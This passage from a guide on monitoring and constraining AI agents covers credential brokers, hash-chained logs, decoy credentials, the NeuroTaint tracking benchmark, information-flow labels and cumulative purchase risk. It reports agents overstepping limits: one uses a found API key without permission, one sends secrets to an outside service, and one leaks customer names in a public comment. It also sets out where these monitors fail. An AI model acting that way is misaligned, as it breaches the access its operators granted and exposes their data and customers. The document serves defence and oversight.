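| Nothing | A deleted branch | Someone used a credential outside the broker |
| A token issued at 02:00 | 40 reads and a deleted branch by 03:00 | The agent, or a thief, used the minted token |
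| One permitted comment | Nothing | The call failed, or GitHub's record is late |

Collecting the services' own logs is the main way to see how an agent used a minted token. This mostly takes storage and staff time, but the company has to check what each service records. Some services log every change but not every read, so a stolen token used only for reading could leave no trace.

The broker's own log has to be reliable as well. Hartman stores it where neither of the broker's two programs can change or delete old entries, and links the entries with hashes. One way to do this is

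*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where each hash covers an entry and the hash before it. If an attacker alters an old entry, every later hash changes. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should also keep recent hashes somewhere else.

Comparing logs would not reveal the leak in report 12, because both logs would contain the same read and comment. The comparison would also miss a PixelLeak repository in an employee's personal account if the company collected only its own organisation's records.

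Receipts have a similar limit. A signed receipt from a shop, or a cloud provider's identifier for a new server, confirms what the shop or provider did in response to a request, but not what happened afterward. It is easy to store and useful in a dispute. Many shops, though, send only an ordinary email, which the company has to match to an order itself.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. The idea is much older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it through fake accounts and files, decoy entries in password databases, and Canarytokens, an online service that supplies ready-made decoys.

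*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random:

P(detect) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

Here *k* is the number of decoys, *m* is the number of real credentials the thief can see, and β is the chance that the alarm fails. With two real keys, eight decoys and a perfect alarm, the chance that the thief sets off the alarm is 80%.

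Decoy keys work better with a broker. If the company has moved every real key off the agent's machine, *m* is zero, and anyone who tries a key from that machine sets off the alarm, unless the alarm fails. The exception is the agent's session token for the broker, which is real.

The formula assumes that the thief cannot tell real keys from fake ones. Decoys made from a simple template may have the wrong length or an invalid checksum. Even a convincing decoy fails if the thief can see which key the agent's programs use, and a thief who knows about the broker may suspect every key on the machine. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* generates decoys from the character patterns of real credentials, but its mathematical guarantee covers the privacy of those credentials, not whether the decoys look genuine.

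Hartman also puts decoys in the broker's own store, where any access triggers an alert and ends the session. This could reveal a break-in at the broker. Decoys can also catch an agent that oversteps only because it is trying too hard to complete its task. Another of OpenAI's September disclosures described a model that found an exposed API key in a public repository and used it without permission while answering a routine question about earnings. An agent that did this with a decoy on the company's machine would set off the alert.

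Decoys take little work, apart from investigating false alarms, such as when a security scanner tests one. They detect attempts to use a secret, so they would have missed the agent that named two customers, which used only its normal access. The company could add a fake customer to the list and have the broker block any message containing that name. This would catch an agent that copied the whole list into a comment, but not one that picked out two real names.

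### Tracking data through the agent

Finding the leak in report 12 requires linking what the agent read to what it later wrote. Software can follow exactly how ordinary programs move data, but a language model may summarise, translate or reword the data, or act differently because of it.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a system that searches for such links after the agent has finished. It uses the agent's full record, including tool calls, memory and the model's reasoning, and runs up to five checks:

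1. Does a unique marker, which the system added to the data when the agent read it, appear in the later action?
2. Do the data and the action share enough wording?
3. Are they similar in meaning?
4. Is any part of a long document similar in meaning to the action?
5. If none of these finds a match, would the agent still have taken the action if the data had been neutral text? Another model judges this.

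NeuroTaint also stores the origin of data with the agent's memory, so it can connect a document the agent read on Monday to a report the agent wrote on Thursday.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a marked source was supposed to reach or influence a sensitive action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, which labels data by source and checks whether it can reach a restricted tool.

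| How the data affected the action | Cases | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied the marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| The agent reused some wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| The agent reworded the data | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| The agent used a small part of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| The data changed the agent's decision without appearing in the action | 40 | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow their system was designed to find. FIDES is also meant to block actions as they happen, not to explain them later. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how it was connected to them.

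The false alarms would matter more in daily use than they did in the test. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of 200 harmless scenarios, or 8%. If the company's agent handled 1,000 reports and leaked data in one of them, that rate would give about 80 false alarms for the one real leak. The rate in daily use might be lower, since most of the false alarms came from deliberately difficult cases. Having Claude Opus 4.6 review the flagged cases removed all 16 false alarms, but only 179 of the 200 real cases stayed flagged.

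Most of the benchmark concerns untrusted text that influences an action. To look for leaks, the company would have to mark its customer list as a source, and NeuroTaint might perform differently than it did on the benchmark. The check took about a quarter of a second per run, but the main burden may be the records it needs. The broker does not have the model's reasoning or memory, so the company would have to collect these from the agent's machine and protect another store of private data. Even then, NeuroTaint would find the leaked names only after GitHub had published them.

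### Restricting messages after a sensitive read

Information-flow control can stop the comment before the agent posts it. Each piece of data gets a label, such as "public" or "private". When an agent reads something private, the agent and everything it then produces are labelled private too. The broker can then refuse to send that output to a public page. It decides from the label without judging what the comment says, so rewording the comment does not get around the control.

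The drawback is label creep, in which the private label spreads until it covers work that contains nothing private. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this in a simulation published in November. They defined the loss of usefulness as

*L* = calls that introduce or carry a private label / all calls.

Suppose the company's agent makes 20 calls for report 12 and the fifth one reads the customer list. Calls 5 to 20 all count, so *L* is 16/20, or 80%. If the agent reads the list at call 19 instead, *L* is 10%. Reading sensitive data as late as possible helps, but the agent usually needs it before writing its reply.

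Gregory and colleagues mostly simulated tasks of 20 calls, divided among five or more agents. The label spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because no other agent had to pass on the private data. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent added about five percentage points to the loss. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor can grow much faster than the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190.

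Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents reduced the loss in every arrangement tested but never eliminated it. The simulation used no language model and blocked no real work, so *L* counts calls that a policy might block. A rule that stopped only public messages would block far fewer calls. The simulation also had no way to remove a label, even when the result was clearly harmless.

Real systems need some way to relax labels, but this is hard to do safely. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the open problems, and finds that many current methods slow agents down substantially. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, a related approach that keeps outside data separate from the steps that decide what the agent does.

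In a simple version, the example company would hold any public comment for a person's approval if the agent has read the customer list in that session. Most comments would then wait until morning, because the agent reads the list for most reports.

### Returning less data

The agent needed the customer list only to find out which version one customer uses. If the broker returned only that fact, the agent would have no other customers' names to disclose.

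TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes what happens without such a limit, based on an account from NordLayer, which sells a tool for monitoring AI use. An engineer asked a coding assistant to check software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a settings file. The file also contained production passwords and a login token for the human resources system. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked on a copy of the project without the file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead.

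A broker would have removed the need to read that token, but the same thing can happen with any large file. The company could replace the agent's access to `customers.csv` with a named connector that returns a version number. The software that manages the queue should choose the customer, because an agent that could look up any customer might rebuild the list one name at a time.

Each kind of question needs its own connector, and the agent will sometimes lack a detail it needs. This approach also works poorly for the source code, since the agent cannot know which files matter until it has read some of them. For the customer list, though, it is probably the best remedy, because the agent cannot reword or misdirect names it never received.

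### Purchases that add up

Purchases can also have combined effects that don't appear in any single record. In October 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks argued that companies have to consider what an agent's purchases, taken together, commit them to. Ten individually permitted purchases might leave a company dependent on one supplier, spread its private data across several services or create overlapping contracts.

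Suppose the example company's agent makes three purchases in a month:

| Purchase | In the ledger | In the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Error monitoring from supplier A | $40 | Renews monthly; A receives customers' error reports |
| Log storage from supplier A | $60 | 12-month minimum; a fee to export the logs |
| Performance monitoring from supplier B | $50 | B also receives customers' error reports |

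The total is $150, far below the limits. But the company has agreed to pay at least $720 for log storage over the year, two suppliers now hold the same customer data, and leaving supplier A would be expensive. If A's contract also barred the company from using any other monitoring service, the purchase from B would breach it.

Renewals can also use up the budget. If the agent starts ten new $40-a-month subscriptions every month, the monthly charges reach the $2,000 limit in the fifth month. In the sixth, the card issuer would decline some of them, perhaps for a tool that the staff rely on. The company might still owe the money, because a declined payment does not necessarily end a contract.

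Thoughtworks recommends checking each purchase against the history of earlier ones, including commitments that do not appear as spending, such as exclusivity, renewals and access to data. It would allow small, well-defined purchases under standing rules, but require further checks for a new supplier, a long contract or a deal that involves sensitive data. It also warns against treating the agent's explanation as a reliable record of why it bought something. These recommendations are based on reasoning about how purchases could go wrong, without measurements of how often they do.

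The company could keep a register of suppliers, renewal dates, notice periods and shared data. The broker could then use ordinary code to add up next month's renewals and refuse a new subscription that would exceed the limit. A person would still have to read the contracts, because the price and payee in a payment request don't show whether a contract has an exclusivity clause.
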